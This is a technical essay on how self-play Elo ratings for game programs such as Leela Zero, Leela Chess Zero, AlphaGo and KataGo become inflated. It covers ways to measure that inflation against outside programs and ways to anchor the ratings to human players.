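Studies of small board games have named the problem but not isolated its cause. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained programs on 5×5 and 6×6 versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, in which players try to line up stones. They used four training objectives, with eight runs for each. They plotted Elo ratings during training, then held a tournament among the 32 best final players and one random mover. In Gobang, programs trained to predict the game's winner had the highest ratings during training, but those trained only to imitate the moves chosen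 by search did best in the tournament.

Wang and colleagues attribute such disagreements to "self-play bias" and recommend tournaments for comparing final players. They use the term mainly because players from separate runs had never played each other. Separate runs have separate rating scales, so their curves would not be comparable even if neither was inflated. The results show that comparing training curves can lead to the wrong conclusion about which player is stronger, but they don't show that shared habits raised the ratings.

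The case that shared habits inflate ratings is therefore weaker than the case for the other mechanisms. The explanation is plausible and programmers' experience supports it, but CRoberson's example shows how similarity might also hide a gain.

### Bias and random error

A long chain of matches also accumulates random error, which is easy to confuse with inflation. If a version scores 60% in 400 games, the resulting 70-point gap has a standard error of about 18 points. Over 30 such matches, the errors partly cancel out, and the standard error of the total grows to about 97 points. Because each error is as likely to be positive as negative, this makes the height of the curve less certain but doesn't bias it upward.

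Bias adds up from link to link without cancelling. In the three-style cycle, 30 links produce about 2,100 points of false gain, and 60 links would produce 4,200. Playing four times as many games per match would cut the random error over 30 links from 97 points to about 48, but it would not reduce the false gain.

The gate turns random error in match results into an upward bias because it promotes lucky candidates and rejects unlucky ones. More games do help in this case. With 1,600 games instead of 400, a candidate no stronger than the current best would almost never reach 55%. It takes less computation to replay the match between each promoted version and the one it replaced, and to use only the new games for the rating. If a version was promoted by luck, its lead will on average shrink to its true size. If it won by exploiting a weakness of its predecessor, it will win the rematch too,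 and only games against older versions or outside opponents will show that the gain was false.

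## Measuring the inflation of a given run

Anyone who has kept a run's checkpoints can measure how much of its rating curve is inflation. The easiest test needs two checkpoints and a few hundred games. More demanding tests need programs from outside the run, or a game simple enough for a computer to play perfectly.

### Distant checkpoints

A match between two checkpoints that the curve places a few hundred points apart measures the inflation between them. If the curve gives the later checkpoint a 300-point lead and the match gives it 200, the curve is inflated by about 100 points over that stretch. A 400-game match measures a 200-point lead with a standard error of about 20 points. For an 800-point lead, the standard error is nearly 90 points because the weaker side wins only about four games.

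Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that re-creates AlphaZero for chess, had a heavily inflated Elo curve in 2018. The project accepted every new network and rated it by a match against the previous one. In May 2018, forum member Albert Silver (not DeepMind's David Silver) tested three of the networks against each other and reported the results in the thread *LCZero* (2018). The official curve put network 253 ahead of network 223 by 241 Elo points, and network 303 ahead by 311. In several hundred games, network 253 came out 8 Elo points behind network 223, and network 303 came out 57 behind.

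Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 368-point discrepancy for network 303. Borrmann (2018), in *Self Elo*, simulated the project's rating method with 450 games per network and 40% draws. Those settings give each match a standard error of about 13 points, which grows to about 114 over 80 networks, less than a third of the discrepancy. The self-play curve kept rising during this stretch even though bugs in the program had damaged the networks and made them weaker. Albert Silver saw network 303 ignore attacks on its king that network 223 handled better.

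Another participant objected that the official matches began from the normal starting position, with some randomness in the choice of moves, while independent testers often used prepared openings. A program that had learned to choose better openings would get no credit for it in the testers' games. A fair test therefore uses the same search budget and openings as the matches used to compute the Elo curve.

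This test cannot detect a weakness that all the checkpoints share. In the Nim experiments, for example, later versions beat earlier ones without learning the rule that decides the game.

### One tournament for the whole run

The next step is to rate every checkpoint in a single fit, using games between distant versions as well as neighbours. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) did this in *SAI* for a Go program on a 9×9 board. Their two training runs produced about 1,000 networks, so a full round robin would have needed almost 500,000 pairings. They used about 13,000, with at least 30 games each, for a total of at least 390,000 games. Each network played those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away. Every fourth network also played a panel of 16 others, and every third played its counterpart from the other run.

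Even so, the last networks of the second run seemed overrated. Morandin and colleagues suggest this was because they had mainly played weaker opponents. The newest checkpoints in any run have no successors to play, so the end of the curve, which developers care about most, rests on the most one-sided evidence.

Choosing pairings well greatly reduces the number of games needed for a rating. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, rated the Go program KataGo together with ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero (a volunteer re-creation of AlphaGo Zero). KataGo's opponents came from Leela Zero's whole history and were picked with a frequency proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. An even match therefore came up about 25 times as often as one with a 99% favourite. Leela Zero's networks played each other whenever they were fewer than 35 versions apart. About 21,000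 games were enough to place all three programs on one scale.

Wu's tournament also contained outsiders, which SAI's did not, so it had a chance of exposing weaknesses common to all versions of one program.

### A fixed outside opponent

Leela Zero's public curve passed 12,000 Elo in August 2018, while AlphaGo Zero's best rating was 5,185. The two scales have different starting points, since Leela Zero's sets random play at zero, but its ratings were higher mainly because of how they were calculated. Leela Zero used a gate like AlphaGo Zero's and added up the Elo gains from each promoted network's match against its predecessor. The project's site showed 15,000 by the time of a Go server forum thread titled *How strong is leela zero actually?*

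The volunteers also tested their networks against ELF v0, an early version of ELF OpenGo that never changed. A forum member called Uberdude collected the results in a thread that chut opened in 2018, *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*

| Date (2018) | Leela Zero network | Its rating on the curve | ELF v0's score against it | ELF v0's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 130 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
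| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

ELF v0's implied rating rose by 882 points between 4 May and 30 July. To see why this measures inflation directly, call Leela Zero's rating L and the lead that a match gives ELF v0 g. ELF v0's rating on Leela Zero's scale is then

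E = L + g

If every point that Leela Zero gained were worth a point against ELF v0, g would fall by as much as L rose and E would stay the same. Any rise in E is the part of Leela Zero's gain that did not appear against ELF v0. Over these three months, L rose by 1,114 points and g fell by 232, from 468 to 236. The remaining 882 points are inflation. Uberdude concluded that the curve was overstating progress by a factor of about five.

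That factor is less certain than the 882 points. If the matches had 400 games, like the project's promotion matches, the drop of 232 has a standard error of about 40, and the factor could lie between 3.6 and 7.3. The factor also depends on the day chosen as the endpoint. Network 157 did better against ELF v0 than network 159, which was tested a day later and belonged to a new series with a larger architecture. Stopping at network 157 gives a gain of 1,076 points on the curve and 300 against ELF v0, a factor of 3.6.

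Measuring progress against a single opponent can also be misleading. Bill Spight, another participant, suggested that Leela Zero's networks had kept weaknesses that ELF v0 could exploit. In that case, their progress against other programs may have been greater than 232 points. Testing against several opponents of different designs would help settle this.

Games against a fixed opponent also give little information once it wins or loses nearly all of them. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian and colleagues therefore measured their main run against a strong prototype and two weaker versions of it, one at about the level of an advanced amateur and the other at that of a typical professional. The run matched the prototype after about a million training steps and was scoring 60% against it at the end. A participant in Borrmann's thread similarly proposed that every new Leela Chess Zero network play a fixed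 reference network, which the project would rate against ordinary chess programs and replace only when the newest networks were much stronger. This would shorten the chain of comparisons from hundreds of links to a handful and so reduce the accumulated error.

### Two curves for one run

Pasqualini and colleagues published both an inflated and a corrected curve for Leela Zero Score. On the curve from the gating matches, which sets the initial random network at zero, the 56th promoted network has an Elo of 4,720.

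For the corrected curve, they used SAI's networks as a yardstick. The best Leela Zero Score network played 200 games against each of four SAI networks:

| SAI network's rating | Leela Zero Score's win rate | Rating this implies for Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 2,727 |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 2,936 |
| 3,000 | 48.0% | 2,986 |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 3,205 |

From these results they estimated the 56th network's rating at roughly 2,950, 1,770 points below the gating curve. They then chose 14 of their own networks and 32 of SAI's, played 207 matches of 20 games between well-matched pairs, and fitted the results together with SAI's earlier games. The corrected curve ended about 1,500 points below SAI's own.

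SAI's ratings are an imperfect reference too. In the last column of the table, Leela Zero Score's implied rating rises by almost 480 points as its opponents get stronger. SAI's ratings place the strongest of its networks in the table 1,500 points above the weakest, but Leela Zero Score's results against them imply a gap of only about 1,020. SAI's scale may be somewhat inflated, despite its 13,000 pairings, or the Elo formula may fit Leela Zero Score badly. Either way, the corrected curve is more trustworthy than the first but still uncertain by a couple of hundred points.

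### An outside rating list

Chess already has an outside scale, the volunteer-run CCRL list, which rates chess programs from large numbers of games among them. How CCRL ratings relate to human ratings is a separate problem. *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, by AlwaysHasIt, compares Leela's self-play ratings with estimates of each network's CCRL rating, based on 150 to 600 games against the ordinary programs closest in strength.

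Between networks 41350 and 42700, the self-play rating rose by 247 points and the CCRL estimate by 74, a ratio of 3.3. But the spreadsheet lists an error of about 20 points between networks, and the ratio differs quite a bit across the run. From network 41550 to 42000, the gains were 108 and 83 points, so the two measures nearly agreed, while from 42000 to 42700 the self-play rating rose by 121 points and the CCRL estimate by only 5.

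In Borrmann's thread, a user called MathAndreas also put the inflation at about a factor of three for the Go program Leela Zero, but gave no data. Uberdude's figures for the same program suggest a higher factor.

Self-play inflation may not be the only reason for the gap in chess. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos played one Leela network against three groups of ordinary chess programs in September 2018, with 72 games per group. The network's performance rating was 3,322 against the group averaging 3,380, 3,137 against the group averaging 3,069, and 3,009 against the group averaging 2,855. It lost more points to the weaker programs than its results against the strongest ones would predict. One reader suggested that it made occasional severe blunders, which cost it games against opponents of any strength.

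Laskos found that the three results agreed if he replaced the 400 in the Elo formula with 1,000. (He gives the common rating as about 3,340, though the scores imply about 3,240.) A strength difference that would be 250 points between two ordinary programs showed up as only 100 when one of them was Leela. If the same compression affected AlwaysHasIt's estimates, it could account for much of the difference between 247 and 74 points. Comparing a self-play curve with an outside list therefore gives a ratio between two scales, only part of which is due to self-play.

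### What the older chess experiments found

Chess programmers were playing programs against themselves decades before AlphaZero. In 1982 Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra ply (one move by one player) appeared to add 246 Elo points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the experiments that followed. In 1990 Hans Berliner's team reported 195 points per ply for their machine Hitech and 232 for Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. Results for other programs ranged from 200 to 228.

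Heinz judged that none of these experiments measured the differences reliably. Thompson's matches had 20 games each and Berliner's had 16. A 200-point lead over 16 games has a standard error of up to 100 points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and his own experiment used a total of 17,150 with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. Haworth (2003) converts the results for the deepest searches into ratings and finds that the tenth ply was worth 115 points, the eleventh 92 and the twelfth 84.

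This literature leaves open whether matches between versions of one program overstate the gains. Heinz, citing Berliner's team, calls the size of self-play rating differences unresolved, and the experiments listed compare each program only with its own close relatives, so there is no measured gain against outside opponents to compare with the 200 points. The drop from about 200 points per ply to about 100 is more simply explained by diminishing returns from extra search, since Heinz's programs searched deeper. Heinz (2001), a short survey of the field that Thompson started, calls some of its topics controversial.

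### Perfect play as a reference

In a solved game, a perfect player can permanently fix the top of the rating scale. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models, saved 2,800 snapshots and set the rating of perfect play at zero. The strongest agents scored evenly against MoHex over 128 games. Ratings below zero came from about 700 million games among the agents, which took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with 500 for training.

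Jones worried that failures of transitivity might have produced the main result, a steady gain in rating as training computation grew. To check, Jones had every agent play 64,000 games against one top-rated agent and rated them from those games alone. Ten times the training computation raised ratings by about 600 points on this measure and 510 in the tournament. If the tournament had inflated the gain, its figure would have been the larger one. The check is limited because the top agent came from the same family as the others. Also, 64,000 games are too few to rate the weakest agents, since a 2,000-point gap implies about one win in 100,000 games.

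*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* ran into the same difficulty at Connect Four. Its weakest agent was almost 1,200 points below a perfect solver, which means about one win in a thousand, and several agents never won at all, so no finite rating fitted them. The paper's weakened copies of the solver were meant to fix this. The solver scores each legal move q, and each weakened copy chooses move a with probability

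π(a) = exp(q(a)/T) / Σ exp(q(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. At T = 0 the copy plays perfectly and at very large T it plays at random, so the copies form a ladder from one end of the scale to the other. The link between network size and rating had almost the same slope against these copies as in games among the agents themselves. Tenfold more parameters were worth about 350 points in the original ratings.

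Both checks are reassuring about ratings from a broad tournament, but neither tests a chain of successive checkpoints from one run, where the Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero problems arose.

Researchers can also count a network's mistakes in chess endgames, because tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested two Leela Chess Zero networks from one run, with self-play ratings of 1,717 and 3,062, on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. Without search, the weaker network chose a move that threw away a win or a draw in 10% of positions and the stronger one in 0.23%. With 400 simulations per move, these rates fell to 0.83% and 0.0035%.

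The improvement was clearly real, but these error rates cannot be converted into Elo points and compared with the 1,345 on the curve. Accuracy can even fall while playing strength rises. In the Connect Four study, the error of the networks' evaluations on a set of random positions first fell and then rose as the networks grew, while their ratings kept climbing. Mistake counts are best for detecting a gap in what a program has learned, such as the one in Nim.

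### Is there a general correction factor?

The table collects the measured cases. The ratio is the gain on the self-play curve divided by the gain on the reference.

| Run and stretch | Gain on the curve | Gain on the reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, 4 May to 29 July 2018 | 1,076 | 300 (ELF v0) | 3.6 |
| Leela Zero, 4 May to 30 July 2018 | 1,114 | 232 (ELF v0) | 4.8 |
| Leela Zero, 4 May to 25 August 2018 | 1,506 | 322 (ELF v0) | 4.7 |
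| Leela Zero Score, whole run | 4,720 | about 2,950 (SAI) | 1.6 |
| Leela Zero Score, last eight promotions | 295 | no relevant gain (SAI) | none |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 41350 to 42700 | 247 | 74 (CCRL estimate) | 3.3 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 41550 to 42000 | 108 | 83 (CCRL estimate) | 1.3 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 42000 to 42700 | 121 | 5 (CCRL estimate) | 24 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 223 to 303 | 311 | −57 (direct match) | none |

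No general correction factor is defensible. The ratio of self-play gain to real gain ranges from 1.3 to 24 within a single chess run, and it is undefined where real progress has stopped, because no divisor turns a gain of 295 points into zero. Inflation is also proportionally largest once real progress has slowed, so dividing a whole curve by three cuts the early part too much and the late part too little.

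The inflation factors for Leela Zero also come from a gated chain of matches between neighbouring networks, with no outside opponent. They cannot be applied to AlphaZero's chess curve, which had no gate and came from a joint fit that included Stockfish.

### Reporting a curve

A developer who wants readers to be able to trust a curve can follow a short procedure:

1. Rate all checkpoints in one fit, with matches at increasing distances: 1, 2, 4, 8 versions apart and so on. For 200 checkpoints and 100 games a match, this takes about 135,000 games, less than 3% of the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.
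2. Include at least three outside programs of different designs, spread over the range of the curve, and freeze their versions and settings.
3. Leave one outside program out of the fit, predict its results from the ratings, and publish the prediction beside the actual score.
4. If the run used a gate, discard the games that decided each promotion and play new ones for the ratings.
5. Publish the number of games per pairing, the search budget, the openings and the settings of the rating program, along with the full table of win rates. *ShuttleArena* sets such a table beside its rating curve and relies only on large gaps that persist across opponents.
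6. Show the self-play curve and the outside-anchored curve together, and state the inflation in points for a named stretch of training.

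## Tying the Go curves to human players

A self-play curve can be compared with human strength only if some player on it has a trustworthy human rating. In 2016, DeepMind placed the original AlphaGo on the human scale through its games against Fan Hui, the European champion. In 2017, it added the Lee Sedol match and rated its newer programs on the same scale. The link between human ratings and the programs' ratings, up to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, depends on about fifteen games against two people.

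### Fan Hui's 2,908

The scale first appeared in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* by Silver (2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo. DeepMind ran a tournament at five seconds a move between AlphaGo, several cut-down versions of it and five older programs, including Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, and computed the ratings with BayesElo. The researchers anchored the scale by fixing Fan Hui at 2,908, his rating on Coulom's list of professionals when they submitted the paper in November 2015.

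AlphaGo's ratings, including AlphaGo Fan's 3,144, should be compared with later versions of the list rather than the July 2015 one. Park Junghwan led the July list at 2,680, and a European champion rated 2,908 can't have been 228 points stronger than him, so the level of the whole list must have risen between July and November. The best players on the later versions are above 3,500, and by that measure AlphaGo Fan was well short of the strongest humans.

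Only ten games connect Fan Hui to the programs. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, with an hour a side plus overtime, and an informal series 3–2, in which each player had three 30-second periods. DeepMind included all ten results in the tournament and ignored the difference in time controls. Eight wins in ten games imply a 241-point lead over Fan Hui, which would put AlphaGo at 3,149. The published rating of the version that played him is 3,140, and the nine-point difference may come from BayesElo's prior. Fan Hui played no other program in the pool, so these ten games set the level of every program in it, down to GnuGo.

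Ten games are too few to set a level precisely. For eight wins in ten games, the 95% range runs from a 40-point Elo deficit to a 635-point lead. The informal games alone would have given a lead of 70 points, and the formal games alone no upper limit.

The older programs had also earned ranks on KGS, an online Go server, which allows a rough check. Amateur players start with kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and then move up through dan ranks. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan, Pachi 2 dan and GnuGo 5 kyu. Silver equates one dan on KGS with about 230 Elo points, so Crazy Stone should have been about 920 points ahead of Pachi, but in the tournament it was 631 ahead. The ranks are the best each program had achieved, sometimes with a different version from the one in the tournament, so this one mismatch doesn't show much. Similar mismatches described below matter more.

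### The bias in AlphaGo's own ratings

For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo at their 2016 values. They also included the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because its ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

The bias was large. In 2016 DeepMind charted the version that beat Lee at about 4,500 and cautioned that the ratings came from self-play. If Lee was near 3,500, a player rated 4,500 would have had less than a 2% chance of losing any of five games, but Lee won one. The later published rating, which includes the human matches, is 3,739, and it reduces AlphaGo Lee's lead over AlphaGo Fan from about 1,360 points to 595.

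Discussing the 2016 chart on a Go forum, pasky said that a program that wins 75% of its games in self-play often wins only 52% against an outside opponent. That reduces a gain of 191 Elo points to 14. He expected a smaller effect among very strong programs but had no data on them.

In the 2016 AlphaGo tournament, the rating gap between two versions of the program was much larger when they played each other than when they played other programs. The cut-down version had no value network and judged positions only by rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. The full version, running on a single machine, beat it 95% of the time, a gap of 511 Elo points. Both versions also played Crazy Stone and Zen, which each received four handicap stones (free moves at the start). Against Crazy Stone, the full version won 77% of its games and the cut-down version won 53%, a gap of 189 points.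 Against Zen, they won 86% and 67%, a gap of 192. The gaps measured against Crazy Stone and Zen have standard errors of roughly 50 to 70 points, so chance doesn't explain the fall from 511 to about 190.

These are the ratings that Silver and colleagues published in 2017:

| Player | Rating | Games against people in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 | none |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | match against Fan Hui |
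| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | none |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | none |

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" does not state whether its 2017 fit included the informal games against Fan Hui. If it didn't, only ten games link the scale to human players, not fifteen. The listed results also omit Master's 60 online wins against professionals. AlphaGo Zero has no reported rated games against people.

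The human games can therefore correct the scale only up to AlphaGo Lee. Master is rated 1,119 points higher and AlphaGo Zero another 327, and this combined 1,446-point gap comes from games between closely related programs. A 1,119-point lead implies about one loss in 630 games, but Silver and colleagues do not report how many games the tournament included.

### Five games in Seoul

AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win implies a lead of 241 Elo points over Lee Sedol, but the 95% range for four wins in five games runs from about −160 to +920. Silver and colleagues do not give the rating they assigned to Lee. Subtracting 241 from AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 puts him at about 3,500, and the range then places AlphaGo Lee between 3,340 and 4,420.

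AlphaGo Zero's claim to be superhuman is better supported than the individual ratings. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, which implies a lead of at least 570 points with 95% confidence. Even if AlphaGo Lee's true rating was 3,340, a 570-point lead would put AlphaGo Zero at about 3,910, slightly above the 3,863 that Shin Jinseo had reached by 2024. This calculation assumes that a lead over AlphaGo Lee carries over fully to games against people, which games between AlphaGo versions can't establish.

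The claim about training time is more open to doubt, because it depends on when a curve passes AlphaGo Lee's rating, and therefore on whether AlphaGo Lee was stronger than the best humans. For AlphaZero's Go curve, Silver and colleagues used AlphaGo Lee's public rating of 3,739, which came from a tournament played at five seconds a move, while the curve's games allowed one second. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol with two hours on its clock, but it may well have been weaker than him at one second a move.

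Readers took the published ratings literally. DeepMind (2017) presented them to the public in a single bar chart, with ratings from about 1,900 for Crazy Stone to above 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer-science blog, used AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 to conclude that it was over 1,500 points above the best human players. A 1,500-point lead would mean losing about one game in 5,600.

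The scale can also mislead readers about which programs were comparable. Uberdude, in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, compared all the versions and pointed out that AlphaZero's 61% win rate was against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. He read that version's rating off DeepMind's chart as 4,350 and put AlphaZero at about 4,500, below AlphaGo Master.

In the same thread, John Fairbairn tried to convert the human–machine gap into handicap stones. He took 200 Elo points to be worth one stone, which meant AlphaGo Zero should be able to give the best human about nine, and he found that hard to believe. Uberdude answered that Elo points don't convert to stones. Leela Zero had decisively beaten a professional, Haylee, in an even game and at a two-stone handicap, then lost easily at three stones.

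### Four routes to one program

A program's human rating can depend heavily on which anchor a researcher chooses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used four methods to estimate the strength of DeepMind's own re-creation of AlphaZero when it played Go with 800 simulations a move. They were interested in this agent because another team had trained a program to exploit it. The agent had never played a person, and they couldn't arrange new games because it was proprietary.

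The starting point was a tournament in *Student of Games* (2021), a paper about a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. With GnuGo's Elo rating set to zero, Pachi was rated 231 with 10,000 simulations a move and 869 with 100,000. The AlphaZero agent was rated 2,099.

The calculation through Pachi at 10,000 simulations has four steps:

1. Give Pachi a human rank. Its authors reported 2 dan on KGS with 5,000 simulations a move and up to 15,000 when needed. Wang and colleagues treated that as 2 dan in the European Go Federation's system, or 2,200 European points, although KGS ranks run slightly high.
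2. Take AlphaZero's lead over Pachi, 1,868 Elo points, and turn it into odds, which come to about 47,000 to 1.
3. Find the European rating that would give those odds. European points are not Elo points, and the chance that player A beats player B is

   p = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A) / (3300 − G_B))⁷)

   where G is a player's European rating. With Pachi at 2,200, AlphaZero comes out at 3,063.
4. Cross over to Coulom's list through someone who has both ratings. Ilya Shikshin, the top European professional, was at 2,830 in the European system and 2,979 on Coulom's list. The European formula makes AlphaZero a 122 to 1 favourite against him, which is worth 834 Elo points, so AlphaZero lands at 3,813.

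The world number one then stood at 3,845. Repeating the steps with other anchors gives very different answers:

| Anchor | Its human rank | AlphaZero's lead over it | AlphaZero's human rating | Expected score against the number one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3,813 | 45% |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | at most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 | 8% |
| GnuGo | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3,174 | 2% |
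| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | −209 | about 30 above Lee Sedol | not given |

Depending on the calculation, the same program is either nearly as strong as the world's best player or expected to win one game in fifty against that player.

The calculation through AlphaGo Lee avoids European ratings but relies on comparisons between more programs. With 16,000 simulations a move, the AlphaZero agent was 3,139 points above GnuGo. The original AlphaZero had won about 60% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, so Wang and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero 70 points lower, at 3,069. They read AlphaGo Zero's rating on DeepMind's chart as about 4,500 and AlphaGo Lee's as 3,739, a difference of 761 points, which puts AlphaGo Lee at 2,308. Subtracting another 240 points for the Seoul match puts Lee Sedol at 2,068, just below the AlphaZero agent at 2,099.

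The 95% range for the Seoul result alone means that the 31-point lead could be anything from a 370-point deficit to a 710-point lead. Reading the chart adds more error. Uberdude's figure of 4,350 for the same AlphaGo Zero would raise Lee Sedol's rating by 150 points and put the agent behind him. Wang and colleagues themselves warned about the time controls, because the calculation implies a game in which Lee had one second a move, and people probably don't gain from extra time at the same rate as programs.

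### Why the routes disagree

A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. The steps through European ratings collapse into one formula:

R = 2979 + d − 2800 × log₁₀((3300 − G) / 470)

Here d is AlphaZero's lead over the anchor in the tournament, G is the anchor's European rating, and 470 is 3,300 minus Shikshin's 2,830. The formula gives the anchor a rating on Coulom's list and adds d. AlphaZero's European rating cancels out, so it doesn't matter that 3,063 is far above the rating of any European player. The anchor's rating on Coulom's list is 1,075 for GnuGo, 1,945 for Pachi with 10,000 simulations, and 2,189 for Pachi with 100,000.

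By human rank, the weaker Pachi is therefore 870 points above GnuGo, but in the tournament it was only 231 above. The 639-point difference is the gap between the estimates of 3,813 and 3,174. The two Pachis are 244 points apart by human rank but were 638 apart in the tournament, and that 394-point difference is the gap between 3,813 and 3,419. Both gaps arise because the anchors' ratings among programs don't match their ranks among people, and neither depends on AlphaZero.

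The Pachi mismatch looks like self-play inflation, because the two players are the same program with different amounts of search. The GnuGo mismatch is in the opposite direction and may come partly from a mistake about GnuGo's rank. Wang and colleagues used a KGS rank of 10 to 11 kyu, but Silver lists a KGS rank of 5 kyu for GnuGo 3.8 at the same level setting. A 5-kyu player has about 1,600 European points, and using that figure raises the estimate through GnuGo from 3,174 to 3,515.

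Pachi's rank at 100,000 simulations is also a guess. Nobody had published a rank for that setting, so Wang and colleagues reasoned from a version running on 64 machines, which reached 3 to 4 dan with perhaps ten times as many simulations. They took 4 dan as the upper limit. Assuming 2 dan would lower the estimate from 3,419 to 3,175.

The European formula is only approximately right. Later in the *Science* thread, a member called jlt compared the formula's scale with results of European tournament games from 2003 to 2018. A gap of 100 European points corresponded to about 50 real Elo points among players of 5 to 10 kyu, where the formula gives roughly 57 to 74. It corresponded to 102 at 1 dan, where the formula gives 106, and to 220 at 6 dan, where the formula gives 187.

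That helps explain why the weakest anchor gives the lowest estimate. Observed results between neighbouring ranks from 10 kyu to 2 dan add up to about 590 Elo points, while the formula gives 843. If the observed figure is right, GnuGo is about 250 points stronger than the formula implies, and so is the AlphaZero agent on that calculation. But self-declared ranks are noisy, which makes rank differences look smaller than they are, so the true gap is probably between the two figures.

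All three estimates also depend on a single player, Shikshin. Near his level, one European rating point corresponds to about 2.6 Elo points, so if his European rating had been 20 points higher that week, all three would have dropped by about 50. Any error in his rating on Coulom's list would shift the estimates by the same amount.

*Student of Games* interprets the same tournament differently. It places its own program, which was more than 1,100 points stronger than Pachi with 100,000 simulations, at "the level of top human amateur, possibly even professional level". The AlphaZero agent was 1,230 points above the same Pachi. Wang and colleagues used a similar margin over Pachi to estimate a strength of roughly the top 100 in the world.

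Finally, the AlphaGo Lee route conflicts with DeepMind's own scale. In the chain that Wang and colleagues built, AlphaGo Lee is 2,308 points above GnuGo. On DeepMind's published scale, the gap is 3,308 points (3,739 minus 431), a thousand more. The two scales agree closely on Pachi, which leads GnuGo by 869 points in Wang and colleagues' chain (with 100,000 simulations) and by 867 on DeepMind's scale (with 400,000). So almost all of the disagreement arises between Pachi and AlphaGo Lee. Few programs of intermediate strength existed to connect them, and AlphaGo lost only one of 495 games to the older programs, so the estimated gap can be off by hundreds of points.

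### KataGo without search

Wang and colleagues had better evidence for KataGo, an open-source Go program that anyone can run. They estimated the strength of its then-latest network playing without search, the same condition under which the AlphaGo Zero network was rated at 3,055.

One estimate came from the KGS server, where three bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. Eight human players ranked near them on KGS also had European ranks, from 6th to 78th. Wang and colleagues concluded from this that the network was about as strong as a top-100 European player.

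The order of those eight players on KGS barely resembles their order in the European rankings. The European number 10 was 53rd on KGS and the European number 78 was 40th. The rank correlation is about 0.36, too weak to place a bot more precisely than somewhere in the top hundred. Wang and colleagues add that people play less seriously online than in tournaments, that some may cheat by using AI, and that they can learn a bot's habits over repeated games while the bot never adapts.

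The other estimate is a chain that starts far above human level and works down:

| Step | Change | Running rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo's prototype, 80,000 visits a move | assumed 400 above the best human (3,845) | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo's final network, same search | +150 | 4,395 |
| Best network from the first KataGo paper, same search | treated as equal | 4,395 |
| That network with 1,600 visits a move | −834 | 3,561 |
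| Latest KataGo network, no search | −823 | 2,738 |

The 400-point start is an assumption based on the prototype's 20–0 record against professionals. The 823 comes from a 3,200-game match in which the network without search won 27 games. The 834 is an extrapolation from games between KataGo networks.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a rating of 2,738, which is 241 points below Shikshin's, as the level of a weak professional. That is compatible with a top-100 European rank. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that the same network is "competitive with top professionals".

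They also compared the result with AlphaGo Zero's network without search, rated 3,055. They expected KataGo's network to be at least as strong because it had far more training, but the chain puts it 317 points lower. Self-play inflation could produce a shortfall like this. The chain goes down from a strong anchor, so inflated gaps make the estimate too low, whereas they would make it too high in a chain that climbs from a weak anchor. If a quarter of the 1,657 points between ELF OpenGo and KataGo's network without search were inflation, the network would be at about 3,150.

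### Choosing an anchor

An anchor should be close in strength to the program it is used to rate. AlphaZero's 1,868-point lead over Pachi predicts about one loss in 47,000 games, so any direct games between them provide almost no information about the size of the lead. The estimate depends instead on results involving intermediate players and on the prior. When the gap is under about 300 points, the weaker side still scores at least 15%, and a few hundred games can measure the gap to within about 50 points.

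The program that links self-play ratings to human ratings should be close in strength to the agent and should have played many people, preferably people with reliable ratings. In the AlphaGo example, no available program met both requirements. AlphaGo Lee was only 209 points from the AlphaZero agent but had played one person five times, while GnuGo and Pachi had long records against people on KGS but were far too weak. Five games at an 80% score leave a standard error of about 190 points, and reducing it to 25 takes nearly 200 games against evenly matched opponents. Those games need to be against people. In the *Science* thread, the member lightvector warned that Elo differences between programs, particularly from self-play, don't necessarily carry over to games against people.

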